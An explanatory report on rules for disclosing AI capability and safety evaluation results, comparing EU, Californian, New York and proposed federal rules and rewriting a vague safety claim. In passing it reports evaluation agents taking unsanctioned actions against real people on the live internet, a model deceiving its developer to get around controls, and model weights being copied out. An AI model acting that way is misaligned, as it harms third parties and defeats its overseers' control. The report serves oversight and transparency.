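# Disclosure rules for AI capability and safety evaluation results

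## Evaluation results and the parties who exchange them

Companies that train large AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or helping with biological weapons, and test how well their safeguards prevent misuse. Governments and independent organisations also run tests. Disclosure rules determine which findings must be shared, with whom and by when. Some of these rules are statutes, while softer ones come from codes that a company may sign, contracts between a company and its testers, and public promises. The rules govern evaluation results, meaning the outcome of a test together with the record a reader needs to interpret it. Without that record, the outcome can be nearly impossible to interpret, as a case from April 2026 shows.

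### One score and what lies behind it

That month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that a model has to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first to do so. The same ten attempts can be reported as a 30% success rate, as an average of 22 of the 32 steps completed (69%), or as the model having "solved" the range, since one success is enough for that.

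Soon afterwards, Anthropic gave AISI a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the model's weights. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint solved the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, double the earlier number. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems that the earlier checkpoint could not complete, in 3 of 10. Both checkpoints were known to the public as Mythos Preview. Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally able, the newer one would still lead by at least this much in nearly one comparison in five. The Cooling Tower result makes a real gain more likely. Either way, readers need to know which checkpoint AISI tested to understand what the score describes.

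Prompts and tools also affect results. OpenAI has described another AISI cyber test, in which the prompt told the agents to act as security experts in a capture-the-flag exercise (a contest to retrieve hidden "flags" from target systems). The prompt also named the simulated networks they were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. AISI gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the OpenAI model's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally stop it from assisting an attack. Switching safeguards off is a sensible way to learn what a model can do, but the results are a poor guide to what a member of the public can get out of the released product.

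AISI ran that challenge 122 times across several models and found that in 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. A table of success rates would not have shown any of this. A transcript records the inputs, outputs and tool calls of a run, so it shows what the model did.

The test environment also affects how a result should be read. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into "Zero Energy", a hardened simulated company network with no planted way in, in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, one standard Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.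 An official of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Both readings can be right, because the models could probably do more with more effort from the tester, and real networks are probably harder in ways the range left out.

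Press reports also differ on how long the attack took and what it cost. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes, at a cost of $50. Help Net Security reported a median of 15.4 hours and $168. The shorter time most likely comes from a single run.

The grading method can also change a score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI researchers, gave full credit on most of its tests if any one of up to 999 submissions was correct. In runs where the model got no feedback, success rates fell on most of the tests when the study counted only the first or only the last submission.

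### Elicitation

Elicitation is the work a tester does to draw out what a model can do, such as improving its prompts and tools or giving it more attempts and time. The same model can fail a task under one set-up and succeed under another. The best-studied factor is the token budget, a cap on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may process in an attempt. *More compute, more capability* reports that none of the models AISI tested could finish The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have accurately reported that no model finished, but the report would have badly misled readers about what the models could do with a larger budget.

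McFadyen and colleagues express this as a curve. For attempt *i*, let *sᵢ* be the final score (1 for a solved task, 0 otherwise) and *κᵢ* the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. Performance at budget *t*, over *N* attempts, is

S(t) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

where the last term equals 1 if the attempt got there within the budget and 0 if it did not. A published score is usually one point on this curve. If the curve is still rising where the tester stopped, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

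The effect of a larger token budget depends on the test. Raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, averaged over six models that differed widely. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added 0.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it did not. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens.

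The token budget also affects summary measures that policymakers quote, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the leading models' estimated 80% horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a shift that could carry it across a danger threshold in a risk assessment. A developer that would have to delay a release if its model crossed that threshold has an obvious incentive to put less effort into the evaluation.

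There are still legitimate reasons to use a small budget. Large budgets cost money, and a fixed cap keeps results comparable over the years, which is why AISI used 2.5 million tokens for its trend line. Governments can also learn from low-budget results what a poorly funded attacker could do. AISI therefore asks only that evaluators state their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. It found that some do, but not consistently.

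### The parties and the four routes

The developer is the company that trains the model; EU law calls it the provider. A regulator enforces the law against developers. For general-purpose models in the EU, this is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A government testing institute runs tests, usually without the power to enforce the law. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. The British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill.

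Third-party evaluators, such as the nonprofits METR and SecureBio, are outside bodies that test a model or investigate its behaviour. Auditors check a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. Their job is wider because it covers the company's security and decision-making as well as the model. The public is everyone else, including customers, insurers and people whose hospital a cyberattack might shut down.

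Developers report results to the public mainly through system cards, which describe their tests of a model. Evaluators told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that no standard determines what evaluation reports include, and details of method can be scant. For example, OpenAI chose the tests, the comparison and the wording when it wrote in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust" than its predecessor to prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads).

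Developers can give regulators material that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish. For example, signatories of the EU Code of Practice give the AI Office a Model Report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards. Several US states also have their own disclosure laws.

Developers want to protect their systems when they share information with outside evaluators, and evaluators want to protect their unpublished test questions, which would lose their value if the developer trained on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) treats the two concerns as one problem. In practice, the developer has more leverage. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information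 and little time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators should work inside the company, because many saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release.

Finally, an evaluator may report to the public. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes how the model found a flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine and built a working exploit. It adds that the test set-up had disabled the browser's sandbox, so the exploit alone would not fully compromise an ordinary browser. Such details make a finding usable. But evaluators who publish also want to be invited back. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back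 in".

### Where the rules come from

Four kinds of rule apply on these routes, and they differ sharply in what anyone can enforce.

| Source of the rule | Whom it binds | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Every developer within its scope | Orders, fines or lawsuits, depending on the powers the statute grants |
| Code of practice | Developers that sign it | Usually no penalty of its own; the regulator can ask the developer to show by other means that it complies with the law behind the code |
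| Contract | The developer and the evaluator | Damages, termination or loss of access; outsiders normally cannot sue |
| Voluntary promise | As a rule, nobody | Bad press, and sometimes a claim that the company misled customers or investors |

Much outside testing depends on contracts and promises. In September 2026 NPR reported that no law required third-party evaluations; the EU's AI Act recommends them. Under the EU Code, evaluators should get "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues note that the Code does not specify what that means in practice. California has enacted standards for verification organisations and a registry of evaluators, but Governor Gavin Newsom left it to an expert group to recommend whether evaluators must work inside the leading companies. The federal Frontier Act would require testing, but it was still a bill when Jefferson Public Radio described it. In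 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary document at the White House that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the pledge. The assessors can hold OpenAI to what it signed, but nobody can hold it to the parts of the pledge that the agreements leave out.

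Not every rule necessarily belongs in statute. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then struggle to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan counters that without strong legal requirements, a company may test only for show. Both worries are reasonable, and which matters more probably depends on how precisely a statute defines an adequate test.

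### Disclosure, authentication and the right to answer

Disclosure means giving an evaluation result and its record to a particular recipient, while access means being able to run the model or inspect its internals. A regulator may receive every result without having access to the model, and an evaluator with access may not learn any of the developer's own results. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reflects this distinction.

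Publication makes evaluation results available to everyone, but often in the least detail. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that the public get summaries or redacted reports, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators read the full text. They have good reason, since many safety and security details are legitimately confidential. But they also concede that public information rarely lets an outsider tell "whether negative findings were softened or withheld".

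Authentication means showing that the tester ran the stated test on the stated model and that nobody altered the record afterwards. The two Mythos Preview checkpoints show why a model's name is not enough to identify the version tested. According to TRT Haber, OpenAI made a related point about Zero Energy, saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version of the model and that the released version had stricter safeguards. That difference is relevant to what the public can do with the product, but it does not rebut a finding about what the model can do with its safeguards off.

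The right to answer gives a person harmed by a finding the chance to see and contest it. That person may be a developer facing a fine, or a claimant who needs a result held in a developer's files. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors in audits without unduly influencing the conclusions. Correction will be hard to separate from influence, because a developer that reads a draft can use the same meeting to point out that the evaluator named the wrong checkpoint and to press for a gentler verdict.

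## What a complete disclosure contains

AI disclosure laws mostly require developers to report their "results" without specifying how much of the evaluation record they must include. Evaluators have written much more specific lists of what a report should contain, but no one is required to follow them. A developer can therefore comply with current laws and still publish a report that an expert could not check.

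### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, evaluation results go mainly to the regulator. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the model's testing process and evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The Act adds requirements for models with "systemic risk". According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), these requirements bind any company that used at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. For such models, Annex XI requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and their results, and Article 55 requires providers to document their adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.

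None of these provisions requires a developer to publish an evaluation result. Article 55 also applies confidentiality rules to any information the regulator obtains under it, including trade secrets.

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice requires more, but only of companies that sign it. A signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market, without waiting for a request. The report must contain all the evaluation results that bear on the model's systemic risks. It must describe how the developer ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human baselines and other versions of the model. The developer must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold.

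The Code also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection matters because a developer that picks its own examples can pick reassuring ones. However, five samples can easily miss uncommon behaviour. In the AISI test where agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, five random transcripts would have had about a 65% chance of including none of those 10. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and signatories must add any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk, though this depends on the developer noticing the transcript and recognising that it matters.

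Signatories attach any available reports from independent external evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow and while leaving the evaluators in control of publication. If no outside evaluator took part, the Model Report must justify that. Kodama and Chen note that a signatory may skip outside evaluation for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The word "available" could matter a lot, because there is no report to attach if an evaluator gave its findings only in a meeting.

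Companies that decline to sign the Code, such as Meta, can show that they comply with the Act by comparing their own measures with the Code's in a gap analysis. The Commission warns in its guidelines that non-signatories may receive more requests for information, since the AI Office will know less about how they work.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, or any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. The Commission can also send a request after a substantiated application from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. The Commission must state in each request the legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, and set a deadline. It sent its first binding requests in August 2026, the month its power to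 enforce these rules began.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. The rules on evaluation results apply only to "large" developers, those with gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Their reports must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from their own internal use of models, normally every three months.

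Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Kodama and Chen point out that the framework is legally binding, and a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Because a company has to run any test it promises in its framework, California has some indirect control over content, but companies also have a reason to promise little.

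New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Kodama and Chen, it requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports than SB 53 but is otherwise quite similar.

SB 53 and the EU Code both cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Only the EU Code lists harmful manipulation, so a finding that a model is unusually good at manipulating people belongs in the Model Report the Code requires.

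Incident-reporting rules do not fill such gaps, because they exclude much of what evaluators find. In California, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls can trigger an incident report, but not if it does so in a test designed to elicit deception. That exclusion is sensible, since developers would otherwise have a reason not to run the test, but it means that outsiders learn of the result only if the ordinary reports include it.

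### The federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives and has no legal force. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

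By 1 December, Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. A week later, no new bill text had followed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

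The July text's content requirements are somewhat stronger than those in California's SB 53. It would require information on "each assessment" of catastrophic risk under the developer's framework and its results, while SB 53 requires summaries. But in the July text's next paragraph, this material is also described as "summaries", which must be machine-readable so that outsiders can check claims about the model. Every developer with a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a transparency report, but only large developers would need a framework, so a smaller company without one might have no assessments to report.

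The table sets out the rules side by side. The New York row relies on Kodama and Chen's comparison with California.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What the regulator gets | What the public gets | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law) | Providers of general-purpose models, with further duties for systemic-risk models | Documentation of tests and results, on request | No evaluation results | None needed, as the documentation is not public |
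| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | The Model Report, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The summary may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards; no set form of explanation |
| SB 53 (California law) | Developers at 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | Summaries of risks from internal use | A transparency report; large developers add summaries of risk assessments and results | To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. The developer describes the character of and reason for each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keeps the full text for five years |
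| RAISE Act (New York law, from January 2027) | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California, with a more detailed framework | Broadly as in California |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026 text) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; "large" ones have over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Unredacted copies of redacted publications; summaries of risks from internal use | A transparency report with each risk assessment and its results | California's grounds, plus the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". The developer describes and justifies each redaction, keeps the full text for five years and sends it to the Commerce Department |

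The most important difference is probably that under the bill, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would automatically receive the text a developer redacts, while in California the developer keeps it on file.

### Missing, selected and wrong results

Suppose a developer tests whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, using five set-ups. The model succeeds in 4%, 6%, 9%, 11% and 38% of attempts, and the developer's framework treats anything above 30% as dangerous. If the developer reports 8% instead of 38%, the result is wrong. If it leaves out the test, the result is missing. If it writes that the model succeeded "in 4% to 11% of attempts across four set-ups", every figure is true, but the developer has selected the results that make the model look safe.

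Selective reporting is the hardest of these problems to catch, because a reader who checks every published number will find nothing wrong. It can happen without bad intent, as when a team tests a model in five set-ups and omits one because it sincerely believes that set-up was unrealistic. The remedy is to report all five and explain why one deserves less weight.

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to an Article 91 request. The fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer remains fully responsible even if its lawyers send the answer. But this duty applies to replies, so whether an answer is incomplete depends on what the Commission asked for. If it asks for "the results of cyber evaluations", a developer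 that tested five set-ups could report four and argue that the fifth was an experiment. A request for every run on every checkpoint, including abandoned ones, would make that argument harder. If the request is too broad, however, a regulator with limited staff may receive more than it can read.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The ban extends beyond the transparency report, so it could cover a blog post or an interview. Developers have a defence if they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This defence would probably protect a company that relied on a grading program that turned out to be faulty despite careful checks, but a company that left out the only score above its own danger threshold would struggle to show that the omission was reasonable.

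The FRONTIER Act would forbid developers to knowingly make an inaccurate statement, or to "convey a false impression", a phrase that fits selectively reported results well. The ban is otherwise narrower than California's, because it applies only to the transparency report and the word "knowingly" would exempt careless misstatements. If the July text became law and displaced the state rules, developers would have a better duty to report results, but the public would lose some protection against misleading statements made outside the transparency report.

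Both American texts also have a gap, because they only require developers to report assessments made under their own frameworks. An alarming result from a research team's side project may not count as one of these assessments, and the company decides what its framework covers. The EU Code is better here because it calls for all results relevant to systemic risk.

### What evaluators think a report should contain

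*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, has the most detailed published list of what to disclose. Its authors work at organisations including METR, SecureBio and GovAI, a research group on AI policy. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The standard covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and asks for the following.

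| Part of the report | What it should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The capability and threat the test concerns; which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability; an example question and response |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions; the scoring method; how the tester wrote the grading criteria and controlled their quality; who or what did the grading, and how; how well graders agreed, or whether anyone compared an automated grader with others |
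| Elicitation | The exact model versions; the safeguards active during the test; the techniques used to bring out the model's abilities |
| Performance | Typical and best scores; the uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human comparison group were, how they took the test and how they scored; or why a human comparison was unsuitable, and what replaces it |
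| Interpretation | Overall conclusions and the evidence for them; what would prove them wrong, and whether the developer registered this in advance; predictions of near-term performance; the time allowed for interpretation before release; notable disagreements |

The disagreement field is particularly useful. If two of a company's five reviewers thought a model was too dangerous to release, a reader would want to know, but none of the three American texts requires that disclosure. Stating in advance what score would count as dangerous is also useful because it stops a developer from choosing the threshold after seeing the result.

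STREAM grades only the reporting of a test, not the quality of the test itself. A developer could fill in every field for a benchmark that measures nothing of interest, but an expert who read the completed report could see that the benchmark was poor.

Canada's AI safety institute published similar advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?* on behalf of the AAIMES Network, an international network of government testing bodies. The document asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the type of user it represents, the method, the exact model and settings, and the limits of the result. It also asks them to disclose conflicts of interest, which STREAM's checklist does not.

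The Canadian guidance recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval, which reflects how much the score could vary with a different set of similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival model with 87 correct answers may be no better. The interval does not account for other errors. If one language model grades another and systematically mistakes evasive answers for refusals, asking more questions will not correct the mistake. The guidance therefore also recommends that evaluators disclose automated grading and how far humans checked it.

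The two documents mostly agree, and neither is binding. The network accepts that disclosure should be proportionate to the system's risk, and warns that an overly rigid format could encourage gaming or hold back innovation. The warning is fair, since developers may fill in a template and stop thinking. But most of the items are facts that a competent tester already has, such as the number of questions and the version of the model, so writing them down takes little work.

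### What developers actually report

McCaslin and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and concluded that many model reports lack enough information on how the developer ran its tests, what the results were, and how they affected its judgement of the model. Some reports compare a model with the "human average" but give no information on how expert the humans were, and others include no human comparison where one would obviously help. Readers often cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model, weak elicitation, or safeguards that the testers did not try hard to bypass.

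Some developers have reported selectively, giving results only for models with their safeguards on. These results are accurate, but a model may be much more dangerous if someone finds a jailbreak (a way of prompting it that defeats the safeguards).

Changes to a familiar test can also confuse readers. In its report on the o3 model, OpenAI used ProtocolQA, a benchmark on laboratory procedures, but changed the multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones. Making the test harder and more realistic was a good reason for the change, but a score on the new version means something different from a score on the published one, so readers need a full account of what changed. Anthropic described a controlled trial of whether Claude 4 helped people plan and acquire biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues consider such trials valuable, but less so if outsiders cannot examine the method.

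These examples are from 2025, and reports may have improved since, but the causes of the gaps are probably still present. Several teams write each report, often under severe time pressure before a launch, so many of the gaps are likely to come from haste. A common template should help with those, but it will do little about a developer that wants to hide something. McCaslin and colleagues cite precedents at Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests, and at the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

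### A one-line claim, rewritten

If a system card stated that "the model does not give significant help with biological weapons," an expert could not check the claim. It does not identify the model version, the people receiving help or the evidence, and it does not define "significant." The following rewrite uses invented figures.

The developer first has to say which model it tested. In this case, it tested the released checkpoint after training out its tendency to refuse dangerous questions. The version matters, as the two Mythos Preview checkpoints showed. Refusals matter because they would otherwise count as wrong answers and make the model seem to know less than it does.

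The developer's evidence for the word "help" is the model's answers to 120 short-answer questions about why laboratory procedures fail. The developer did not watch anyone try to do laboratory work with the model. Measuring help directly would have required an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who do not. The developer should therefore limit its claim to answering troubleshooting questions.

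Judging whether a score is "significant" requires a comparison. Thirty specialist biologists with web access averaged 63% on the same questions. Before the test, the developer decided to rule out specialist-level ability only if the model's whole 95% interval fell below that average. Without a rule set in advance, a developer could call nearly any score insignificant.

The model answered 55 of the 120 questions correctly, which is 46%, with an interval of 37% to 55%. So far the original claim looks defensible. But the expert will ask about other conditions, as STREAM does. When the developer gave the model web search and ten times the token budget, it answered 70 questions correctly. That is 58%, with an interval of 49% to 67%. The interval now includes the biologists' average, so the developer's own rule no longer lets it rule out specialist-level ability. The honest version reads:

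> We tested the released checkpoint, with refusals trained out, on 120 unpublished short-answer questions about why laboratory procedures fail. It had one attempt at each question. It answered 46% correctly in our standard set-up (95% interval 37% to 55%) and 58% with web search and ten times the token budget (49% to 67%). Thirty specialist biologists with web access averaged 63%. Two other biologists graded all answers without knowing who wrote them and agreed on 93% of them. Before testing, we decided to rule out specialist-level ability only if the whole interval fell below the specialists' average. The second interval includes that average, so we cannot rule it out. We had eight days to interpret the results before release, and one of our four reviewers favoured a delay. We wrote the questions ourselves. We have not tested whether the model helps people carry out laboratory work.

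An expert would otherwise have to ask for each of the remaining details. Because the questions were unpublished, the model is less likely to have seen them in training. Blind grading prevents graders from favouring the humans or the model, and the agreement rate shows how much the score depends on the grader's judgement. The eight days and the reviewer's dissent help readers judge how settled the conclusion was. Readers who know that the developer wrote the questions can allow for a test that may be too easy or too hard.

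The developer may still have a good case for release. It could argue that 58% is below 63%, that its rule was very cautious, or that the released model will refuse these questions anyway. A critic could reply that an even larger token budget might have raised the score again. The whole disclosure takes less than a page, and it would let both sides argue from the same evidence.

### When the detail itself is dangerous

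STREAM also asks for an example question with the model's response, which the paragraph above leaves out. In a test about dangerous pathogens, a correct response could give an attacker a little practical help. In such cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer omit the sensitive detail from the public report, show it to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the report.

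The Canadian guidance offers a partial substitute. Evaluators can describe how they built and validated the dataset and publish synthetic examples that resemble the real questions. In the invented case, the developer could print a question of similar difficulty about a harmless yeast. Readers would learn the style and rough level of the test, but they would have to trust the third party that the real questions were equally hard. The third party should therefore state how many questions it read and whether its staff had the expertise to judge them, not just that it reviewed the evaluation.

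For jailbreak results, the guidance suggests sending the method securely to the developer or to trusted government institutions, and withholding from the public anything that would help someone repeat it. A developer can usually still publish how often the attack worked and how long it took to find. Customers can use those figures to decide whether to rely on the safeguard, and the figures would help an attacker little.

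Sometimes, though, the finding is more dangerous than the method. Suppose the model in the example does far better than specialists on one category of question. Naming the category would tell an attacker where the model is most useful. The developer could report that the model exceeded the specialists in one of six categories and have the third party confirm how serious the finding is. That is much better than giving only the overall average, which would hide the finding. Outside experts still could not judge whether the category is a real bottleneck for an attacker or a trivial step.

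All three redaction regimes would allow this omission on grounds of public safety, but they would also make it easy to omit too much. The FRONTIER Act would also allow redactions that protect "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could cover a jailbreak method, but a developer might also use this ground to remove the method's embarrassing success rate. For reports by the independent verifiers it would license, the bill allows only redactions that are "reasonably necessary" and lets officials ask for a review of overbroad ones. Neither limit applies to a developer's own transparency report, although the Under Secretary would receive the full text and could write rules on how developers must justify redactions.

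In California, a developer that withholds a dangerous finding must describe the redaction, but only as far as safety permits, and SB 53 does not require it to send the withheld text to the state. The findings with the strongest case for secrecy could therefore stay in the company's files for five years without any outsider reading them.

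## When results are due and how late ones are treated

Five events trigger a disclosure deadline under the current rules: a developer releases a model, substantially modifies it, uses it internally, learns of a serious incident, or gets a request from a regulator. Finishing a test does not trigger one, so a developer that gets an alarming result in March and releases the model in June usually doesn't have to disclose that result to anyone until June, unless the result concerns internal use or amounts to an incident.

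### Release and modification

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice, the Model Report is due by the time a signatory places the model on the market. The signatory must confirm its risk framework at least two weeks before that date and within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model falls under the systemic-risk rules.

A signatory may deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late "to facilitate the placing on the market" if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report has to explain why the signatory considers the risks acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape. It does not have to include the evaluation results or the outside evaluators' reports, so the AI Office may not have this evidence for up to three weeks after release.

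If a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its case for accepting the risk, it must reassess the risks and update the report before the changed version reaches the market. If something else undermines the case, such as a near miss or a better test method, the signatory should update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem. After confirming an update, the signatory has five business days to send it to the AI Office. The 15-day extension is also available for updates.

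Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They don't need to do so if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, if the model counts as similarly safe to or safer than a reference model, or if they will release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception saves work on a report that a new one will soon replace, but it depends on a planned release date, which can slip.

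*California SB 53* (2025) sets a simpler deadline, with no grace period. Developers must publish a transparency report for a new or substantially modified model by the time they deploy it. However, developers largely decide which modifications require a new report, because their own frameworks define which ones are substantial enough.

SB 53 also does not generally require developers to update a transparency report after a model's release. Suppose a developer finishes a biological-weapons assessment two weeks after launch and the result is bad. The Code would require an updated Model Report if the result materially undermined the developer's case for accepting the risk. Under SB 53, the developer could probably wait to report the result until it next substantially modified the model, as long as it made no misleading statements about the risk in the meantime.

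New York's RAISE Act will apply the same release deadline from 1 January 2027. The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so older summaries of the law are unreliable. Kodama and Chen's January comparison describes New York's frameworks as more detailed than California's, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* concludes that the amended law requires frameworks and transparency reports identical to California's.

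### Internal use, incidents and requests

A model that a company uses only internally does not trigger a Model Report or a transparency report, because nobody has placed it on the market or deployed it. The American laws partly cover such models through the internal-use summaries that large developers send to the state. In California, these are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. In New York, the developer can also ask for a different schedule, but the state office that receives the summaries must agree to it, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance. California therefore gives developers more room to choose a slow schedule.

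Incidents have the shortest deadlines.

| Rule | Incident | First report due | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days | As above |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days | As above |
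| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | As above |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | On discovery |
| SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | On discovery |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident occurred, or has the facts for a reasonable belief that one did |
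| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | On discovery |

The EU code of practice and California law define reportable incidents differently. If thieves steal a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, a signatory to the code has five days to tell the AI Office. In California, the theft alone is not a critical safety incident, because unauthorised access to the weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

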